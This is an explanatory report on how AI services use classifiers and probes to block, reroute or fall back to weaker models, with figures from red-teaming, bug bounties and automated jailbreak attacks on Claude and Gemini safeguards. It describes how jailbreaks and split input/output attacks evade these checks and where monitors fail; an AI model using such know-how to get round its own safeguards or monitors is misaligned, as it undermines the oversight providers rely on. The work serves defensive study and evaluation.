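# Blocking, rerouting and fallback to weaker models: how classifiers govern AI services at runtime

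## How a deployed AI service can intervene in a request

Companies that sell access to AI models check requests and answers in real time. Most of this checking is done by classifiers, which are automated checks, separate from the model's own judgement, that each score a request or an answer for one kind of risk, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When the score is high enough, the service intervenes. It may stop the answer or send the request to another model, often a weaker one. By late 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, both used checks of this kind on their strongest public models.

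Falling back to a weaker model can let companies release a new model sooner. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately kept the model from answering almost all biology questions. People with harmless biology questions got answers from a less capable model instead. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

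### What a service contains besides the model

An AI service is built around a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights stay fixed from one request to the next, but the parts around them can change. A system prompt contains instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Classifiers score inputs and outputs. A router picks the model that will handle the request. Account rules determine what a customer may use, which can depend on the plan they pay for, whether they have proved their identity, and their past behaviour.

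Real services often have more layers than this. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of output filters, lists banned phrases, trained classifiers and a second model that judges the first one's output. For models that run code or use tools, it also lists a monitor that inspects each action and can halt the run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's own layers as refusals the model learns in training, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection", which looks for abuse outside the live exchange.

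The classifier is separate from the decision about what to do with its score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, leaves that decision entirely to the application, which may let a prompt through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user what they meant, log it, or pass it to a human reviewer. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for services built on small models, keeps its moderation rules and thresholds in a configuration file that the operator controls, so they can rewrite the safeguards without retraining the model, or swap the model and keep the safeguards.

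Classifiers also read more than the user's latest message. On the Fable models, they cover everything the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. That includes stored memory, files and web search results, so text someone else wrote can trigger a classifier in a user's conversation.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two services, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its output to copy its abilities). Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where no classifier fires.

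The two names therefore stand for two sets of permissions. At launch, Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the same model with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, again describes one underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos open to organisations that apply through a verification programme. Such programmes are a form of verified access, in which the provider relaxes the classifiers for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

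### What can happen to a borderline request

Suppose a developer's program crashes whenever it opens a certain file, and they give Fable 5.2 the crash report and ask why. The report shows that the program wrote past the end of a block of memory. This may be an ordinary bug, or it may also be a security flaw, because someone might be able to craft a file that uses the overwrite to run their own code on another person's computer. To fix the bug, the developer has to know which input causes the overwrite and what it damages, and an attacker would start from the same facts.

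In the simplest case, no classifier flags the request, and the primary model answers it. The primary model is the one the user or developer chose, here Fable 5.2. Anthropic intends to allow everyday security work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "triaging security issues" as a permitted use of the Opus models, the tier below Fable, and exploit generation as one that may trigger a check. The crash report falls somewhere between these two uses.

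The model itself may also refuse a request, replying that it will not help, as its makers trained it to do. This does not require a classifier. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and then added classifiers.

A block comes from outside the model. The service stops the primary model from answering, either before it has produced anything or partway through, which may leave the developer with an incomplete answer. Confusingly, Anthropic's programming interface labels a block a "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block arrives with "refusal" as the recorded reason for stopping, while the model's own refusal is ordinary text. The launch-day guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, gave the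 same stop reason for blocks and the model's own refusals, and pointed developers to a separate category field to see which classifier had fired. OpenAI's help pages distinguish system-level messages that "block, slow, or reroute" a request from replies in which the model responds but declines.

Instead of leaving the developer with nothing, the service can have another model answer. Any such switch is rerouting. The other model need not be weaker, as the larger model on HaloGuard's list of options shows. Where the service sends a flagged request to a less capable model, the rerouting is a fallback, and this is what would most likely happen to the crash report if Fable's cybersecurity classifier fired. Claude Opus 4.8 would run the request again in the same conversation, under a notice that the model had changed. At launch Opus 4.8 took every fallback from Fable 5. Anthropic has since divided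 the work by subject:

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback |

"Dual-use" describes work that can serve good or harmful ends, such as virology. On all of these models, the service blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning and offers no fallback. Opus 4.8, the second model, has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse the crash report.

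Settings outside the classifier partly determine whether a flagged request is blocked or sent to a weaker model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable switches to Opus automatically. If the user has turned off switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Fable through the API have to configure the fallback themselves. If they don't, a request that would have gone to Opus in the apps is blocked, even with the same classifier score.

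A service can also keep the primary model and change what it produces. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for the languages of Southeast Asia, compared plain blocking with two such methods: adding a cautionary instruction before the model answers, and rewriting harmful passages afterwards. Both did better overall than blocking. A provider can use either method openly, but it becomes hidden degradation if the provider weakens the primary model's answer without telling the user. The developer would get a reply under Fable's name, perhaps vaguer or less thorough than the model could have given, and would have no reason to look for another source. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard of this kind for requests about building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic quickly replaced it after an outcry.

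Finally, a provider may treat a flag as evidence about the account and restrict what that account can do next. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious Codex traffic, it relied on account-level checks, and affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. The company said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. An account's status can also affect how the model responds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes training the model to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two developers who submit identical crash reports might therefore get different replies from the same model, even if no classifier has blocked either request.

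### Mistakes and the threshold

If the developer only wanted the program to stop crashing and a classifier flagged the request, that was a false positive, a harmless request classified as harmful. A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier let through, such as an attacker's crash report that Fable answered in full.

The threshold is the score above which the service intervenes. Lowering it stops more attackers but also more developers. HaloGuard's developers expect a consumer chatbot and a research environment to apply different thresholds to the same scores. To let fewer attackers through while also stopping fewer developers, a provider needs a more accurate classifier. For some policies, however, no program can classify every case correctly, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* concludes that better engineering cannot remove the trade-off in those cases between stopping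 harmless outputs and missing forbidden ones.

Providers who fear false negatives more than false positives can deliberately set the classifier's boundary wide. Anthropic calls the extra band a safety margin. Requests in this band are very likely benign, but the classifier blocks them so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. The crash report may well fall in that band. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with a new cybersecurity classifier, after a suspension under US export controls. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged benign requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

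### Switches that have nothing to do with safety

Services also reroute requests to save money, so a user who gets an answer from a different model may not have triggered a classifier. A service may use a cheaper model because the task is easy or because the customer has used up an allowance. In one case unrelated to the content of the requests, a customer of the code editor Cursor kept choosing GPT-5.5 but getting Cursor's own Composer 2. According to the reply in the forum thread *Switched to Composer 2 after reaching API limit on every request*, the customer's premium quota had run out on 13 May, and every request since then, between about 80 and 420 a day, had gone to the cheaper model.

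Failover can also be mistaken for safety fallback. When a model is overloaded or down, a service may send its traffic to one that is still running. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a classifier's decision triggers its safety fallback, and if the requested model is overloaded or has reached a rate limit, the developer gets the error unchanged. A capacity problem can still prevent a safety fallback. If the classifier flags the crash report while Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the service does not attempt the fallback, and the developer receives a block and the name of a model to try directly instead of a weaker answer.

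These cases differ in what causes the switch. Safety routing depends on the content of the request or the record of the account, cost routing on cost, and failover on the state of the servers. Users often cannot see the cause. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* gives a single list of reasons why a model may be unavailable or an account's capabilities limited, including a model at capacity, an exhausted usage limit, suspected breaches of the terms and failed login attempts. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a forum thread about paying customers whose requests went to a smaller model, the company replied that access may depend on "account activity" and that it could give no further details of the checks.

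### From filters to fallbacks

Developers first tried to prevent misuse by training the model itself to decline harmful requests, but this did not stop all of it. From 2023 onwards, researchers added separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. By January 2026 such monitors were standard for frontier models, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). SEA-SafeguardBench, published in December 2025, reported that the most common way to use them was still simply to block a flagged request and return a fixed refusal. Anthropic's system worked similarly in September 2025. A classifier cut off the answer as it was streaming, and Anthropic charged for the output up to that point and left the developer to reset the conversation.

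In February 2026, OpenAI used classifiers to reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI also opened a verified-access programme for security professionals whose work the classifiers might disrupt.

Until June, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of queries about biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company extended them to most of biology and chemistry and made fallback the normal response to a flagged request in its apps. At first, Fable 5 could fall back only to Opus 4.8, according to the documentation for testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By the autumn, Anthropic's newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models also had classifiers that could decline requests. Opus 5, which takes over biology questions from Fable, may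 therefore pass a cybersecurity question to Opus 4.8.

Some of OpenAI's classifiers monitor the model instead of the user. Since September 2026, monitors have checked GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps. When a monitor flags a step in ChatGPT or Codex, the task pauses and the user may have to review the action before it continues. In the API, the task stops.

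## How the classifiers decide

The classifiers on Claude and on Gemini, Google's family of models, are themselves machine-learning models, so nobody writes the exact rule they use to score a request. Their developers describe what they want to catch, train a model on examples that fit the description, and choose a threshold.

### From written rules to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method from which Anthropic's current classifiers descend. The method starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For chemical weapons, the harmful list included buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and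 the harmless list included high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The researchers found the harmless list essential for keeping false positives down. A classifier trained only on harmful examples may learn to flag any discussion of chemistry.

The researchers then turn the list into training examples. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes questions for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless questions from contractors. None of this requires users' conversations, and developers can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating the examples again. But invented examples may not resemble what people type, and Anthropic's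 researchers have named more realistic training data as one way to improve the classifiers.

Anthropic built the cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company began with a collection of cyber exchanges that broke its rules and expanded it to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then kept adding attacks from its own automated red-teamers, programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, because it thinks these tasks would make widespread abuse possible.

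Training adjusts a model until its scores match the labels on the examples. In 2025, Anthropic started with versions of Claude. The classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false positives when they were larger, or were trained with more examples or more kinds of rewriting.

The trained classifier only produces a score. To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the rate of wrongful refusals on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

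These choices can greatly change how much traffic a classifier refuses. The first prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With better training and new thresholds, a classifier using the same constitution refused about 1.74%. Another version, whose constitution covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

### Checking the request, the answer or both

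An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It can stop a harmful exchange before the user sees any of the answer, but it can't take the model's answer into account. An output classifier reads the answer itself. People expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the 2025 output classifier produced a new score after every token (a word or a piece of a word) instead of using the simpler method of waiting for the full text. It ended the answer as soon as one score passed the threshold.

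The classifier has to estimate, from the part written so far, whether the whole answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict the final label from every possible starting portion of the text. At first they compared each token's score with the label. As training went on, they gradually switched to comparing the highest score so far, because in live use a single high score ends the answer and later low scores cannot restore it.

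Using both classifiers prevented more harmful answers than using one. On a sample of prompts from red-teamers, a Claude model with ordinary refusal training gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and the two classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The surrounding software also has to act on the classifier's decision. In one red-teamer's report that first looked like a complete success, the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through.

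Checking the request and the answer separately can miss an attack in which each looks harmless alone but the danger is clear when they are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploited this gap in the 2025 design. These attacks often made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% correct to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The researchers took the large difference between the two as a sign that someone could find an attack that weakened the model less.

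Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then scores the answer a few tokens at a time in light of that request. To compare the two designs, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but chance could fairly easily explain the drop, since the older rate would predict only about four discoveries in 226,000 queries. A better reason to trust the design is that it closes a known gap. It also took 50% more compute to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

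### Probes and two-stage screening

Fable 5's cybersecurity system keeps this cost down by checking in two stages. When the developer from the previous section asks about a crash report, a small probe scores Fable's internal state as it processes the report. If the score is low, Fable answers without a second check. If the score suggests the exchange is suspicious, the system sends it to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. The service then uses both scores to decide whether to block the answer. If it does, a weaker model may take over.

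The probe is cheap because it reuses work that the primary model has already done. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next token. Normally the service throws these away. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

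Here, a is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. Training the probe adjusts w and b and leaves the primary model unchanged.

One problem with a probe in this basic form is that a single alarming word can produce a high score in a harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens during training and kept a running average in live use.

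The other problem is that each training exchange has only one label, even though a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If the same opening appears in two examples and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 for that opening, although the opening itself is harmless. To avoid this, the researchers weighted the error at each token in proportion to e^z, using the averaged z. Tokens with low scores then get little weight, so the probe can score the opening as safe and raise the score only when the harm appears. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which suits a system where one high score stops the answer. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and they worked best together.

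A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier model. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, their probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which makes it better suited to a first check than to a final decision.

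The two stages save compute because the second classifier runs only on the exchanges that the first passes on. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses c, and the first passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average is c + f units per exchange. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges, for a total of about 0.43. With a probe as the first stage, c is almost zero. The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which agrees with the reported saving.

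The first stage can have a low threshold because a false positive there only uses some extra computation. When the first stage flags an exchange, the system, as Anthropic puts it, "escalates it to a manager" instead of refusing. False negatives are more serious because a harmful exchange that the probe scores as safe never reaches the second classifier.

For exchanges that reached the second stage, the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 weighted the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them improved the result more than combining two language-model classifiers, which agreed with each other more closely.

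Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
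| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in cost. The final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of January 2025. The security ranking is less certain because the three newer designs differ by only a few discoveries.

The size of the improvement for harmless users also depends on which figures are compared. Anthropic reported an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The 0.05% came from a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the new system scored without acting on the result. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it flagged only 0.073%, and two of the newer designs flagged less than the final one.

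Fable's system has to recognise long tasks as well as single questions. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A real attacker would also try to hide the purpose of the work, which the test did not do.

Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a simple linear probe missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts. It averaged its scores over the whole prompt, and a few harmful lines barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The design the team chose for further tests averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, and it missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took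 22 times the resources.

DeepMind's two-stage system has two thresholds for the probe. It passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A cheaper setting still did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In Anthropic's design, the second classifier reviews everything above the probe's threshold, including the highest-scoring cases.

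The Gemini results also show how hard it is to separate attack from defence in cybersecurity:

| Share of requests misclassified | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

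The study covered only requests, not answers. Its findings guided the probes that Google has since put on Gemini, but the team says its techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### How the classifiers held up against attackers

Most of Anthropic's red-teaming looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues gave the example of an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, about what their best red-teamer achieved. If the steps are independent, that attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps. A universal jailbreak removes the difficulty of succeeding at every step, because whatever works at one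 step also works at the others.

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the 2025 prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None got all ten test questions answered with a single jailbreak. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about a service people would want to use. Anthropic tested the more practical chemical-weapons version with automated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

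A public challenge in February 2025 had less favourable results for the classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get eight questions about chemical weapons answered. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The rules helped the attackers because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and an automated grader showed participants whether an answer contained enough detail, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions.

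Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme had not found a universal jailbreak in the previous two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak may therefore partly reflect who took part and what tools they had.

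For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic set itself a limited goal. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The system card reports these results from around the launch:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyberattack questions within hours; later, several steps of some longer attacks, but no reliable completion |
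| Public bug bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, a security firm, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five more looking for a universal one | One working attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
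| 10a Labs, another security firm | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of tasks completed on Fable 5, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |

The automated attacker's figures are the easiest to interpret because the same program attempted the same kind of short tasks on each model. It could also go back and try again after a block. But the models differ in more than their classifiers, and Fable's own refusals may explain some of the gap.

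The bounty results deserve more caution. Participants could not use the programming interface for highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. In addition, most of them attacked Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic had to train a separate probe because each probe reads the activations of one particular model. The two systems were similar but not identical.

UK AISI's test was short and still under way at launch, and the institute warned against using the time it took as a measure of how strong the safeguards were. Even so, the test showed that experts could get some harmful answers quickly. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and none worked. The classifiers therefore seem to stop people who copy existing methods much more reliably than people who can develop new ones. Long attacks were harder still, and 10a Labs found that the classifiers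 responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared, which gives an attacker more chances to be caught as the work goes on.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's 30 June 2026 announcement that Fable 5 would return included a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. Looking for security flaws is ambiguous because defenders and attackers both do it, while building a chain of working exploits is clearly harmful. Anthropic wants to block both ambiguous and clearly harmful requests, and its safety margin extends the blocking to some that are probably benign. The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find this frustrating.

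The margin catches harmful requests that happen to score too low and, according to Anthropic, also protects against weak jailbreaks. Suppose that ambiguous requests normally score 0.5 or more and that some trick lowers every score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.45, an ambiguous request that used to score 0.5 would score 0.3 and get through. With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier would still flag it, and the trick would unlock only requests that used to score between 0.2 and 0.4, which are probably harmless.

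A wide margin helps only against jailbreaks that have a small effect. A method that makes a plainly harmful request look entirely innocent gets past a wide margin as easily as a narrow one. Anthropic's diagram separates minor jailbreaks, which reach only the margin or sometimes ambiguous requests, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

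Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. Its main example was the bypass that Amazon researchers found and that led to US export controls on the model. Fable had identified several software flaws and written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the demonstration task to eight other models, including the small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. UK AISI's earlier results are harder to call minor, since its testers sometimes got Fable through several steps of a malicious task.

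A provider can create a margin by lowering the threshold or by writing broader rules. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, which shows how much the rules can matter. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the original fallbacks happened because the first classifier was imprecise, and blocking those requests added little lasting protection.

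A change in the rules can also alter what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because Anthropic now lets people use the model to find software flaws, though not to develop exploits for them. That part of the improvement would have appeared even if the classifier had become no better at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones.

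### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

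Of roughly 10,095 flags, 95 are correct, or fewer than one in a hundred. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 1,000 wrong flags, but those would still be more than nine in ten of all flags. Anthropic measured a flag rate of 0.05% on real traffic. At that rate, a service would flag 5,000 of 10 million requests, and if only 100 were harmful, at least 98% of those flags would be wrong.

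A single flag is therefore weak evidence that a user means harm. A provider that suspended every account after one flag would suspend accounts over about 100 innocent requests for each harmful one. But harmful requests are presumably more common among accounts that have already triggered several classifiers, so a flag on one of those accounts is stronger evidence.

The classifier in the example can still do more good than harm, because missing a dangerous request can be much more harmful than flagging a harmless one. It makes about 105 wrong flags for every correct one, so it is worth having if a correct flag prevents, on average, more than 105 times the harm that a wrong flag causes. This is easy to believe when correct flags stop help with a biological weapon and wrong flags give students slightly worse answers about cells, but not when correct flags only stop requests to write rude messages.

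Google DeepMind made a judgement of this kind when it set its probes' thresholds. It gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, explaining that real attacks are very rare. The weights apply to rates, so they don't show that the company cared more about convenience than about safety. In the example, there are about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so under the same weights one missed attack would count as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

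The amount of harm a correct flag prevents is hard to estimate. Many people who ask for something dangerous would never act on it, and others can try again or use a different model. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each block and a provider can notice repeated flags on one account. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of requests does not show whether attackers or providers gain more from repeated attempts.

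False alarms are also spread unevenly across topics. An overall rate of 0.1% may barely affect someone who uses the model for recipes but greatly affect someone who works in security. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The probe DeepMind chose wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, almost ten times its rate for ordinary coding requests. At that rate, a security analyst who asked 50 harmless security questions a day would trigger the probe about three times, and a long automated task with many checks could trigger it more often.

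## Blocking a request and falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, the subject of the request determines what happens next. Anthropic uses the same routes for both models:

| What the classifier detected | Who answers | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
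| Building frontier AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| An attempt to extract the model's reasoning | Nobody | Yes |

The fallback model depends on the subject of the request because the weaker models have different strengths. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries in biology, so Opus 5 can answer biology questions flagged on Fable 5, with safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own fallback, so requests flagged on Fable 5 go straight to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 has more knowledge of biology than Opus 5, so it has a biology classifier like Fable 5's.

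When Fable 5 launched, attempts to extract its reasoning also fell back to Opus 4.8. Now they are blocked with no fallback. A weaker model's reasoning can still be worth copying, so a fallback would expose some of what the classifier protects. Innocent developers also trigger this block, for example when a prompt asks the model to fill in a scratchpad before it answers. Anthropic advises them to ask for a short explanation instead, or to read the reasoning summary that the API supplies separately. Most therefore lose only the time it takes to rewrite a prompt.

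### Blocks before and during an answer

If the block comes before any output, the service runs the same request again on the fallback model. The developer with the crash report waits through Fable's blocked attempt and then for Opus 4.8 to start answering.

When a block comes in the middle of an answer, the result in the API depends on whether the developer's program shows the answer as the model writes it or waits for the whole text. If it shows the answer as it arrives, Fable's words stay on the screen and Opus 4.8 continues from where they stop. Anthropic passes Opus only the written text, not Fable's private reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the program waits, the service discards Fable's part and Opus starts the answer over.

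Letting Opus continue from Fable's text is convenient for an innocent user, but it slightly weakens the protection. Fable is the stronger model, and even though the classifier stopped it before it went too far, the text it leaves for Opus may already contain a good plan.

### Staying on the weaker model

In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch. The user can go back to Fable at any time, but the flagged request remains in the conversation, and the classifier reads it again with every new message. Anthropic says editing the earlier message before retrying often helps.

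The API has a similar rule, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, requests in the same conversation go directly to the model that answered if they have fallback turned on. This avoids paying for an attempt that Fable's classifiers would probably block again.

One flag can therefore lead to many weaker answers. If the developer pastes in the crash report as the third of forty messages and never switches back, Opus 4.8 also answers the other thirty-seven, even if they are about the colour of a button, so the share of conversations affected is more informative than the share of requests. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), puts it at less than 5% of sessions. The effect is smaller in programs that run several agents at once because, as Bricken and colleagues explain, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to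 Opus, while the others stay on Fable.

The fallback model can also block the request. If Opus 4.8's classifiers flag the crash report as well, the developer can edit it and try again, or apply for verified access if the work is defensive. In the API, developers can name up to three fallback models, which the service tries in order. If all of them decline, the developer receives the last model's block. In the apps, a biology question gets no further fallback if Opus 5's own biology safeguards block it.

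### Apps and the API

Fallback happens automatically in the apps, but API developers have to request it with every call, since no setting turns it on for a whole account. It is easy to miss a call, because the code behind a "try again" button or an agent's subtask may build its own request and leave fallback out. Anthropic warns that software that only checks for errors will miss the resulting blocks, because the API reports a block as a successful response. Fallback is also unavailable for bulk requests, so developers have to collect the blocked ones and send them again.

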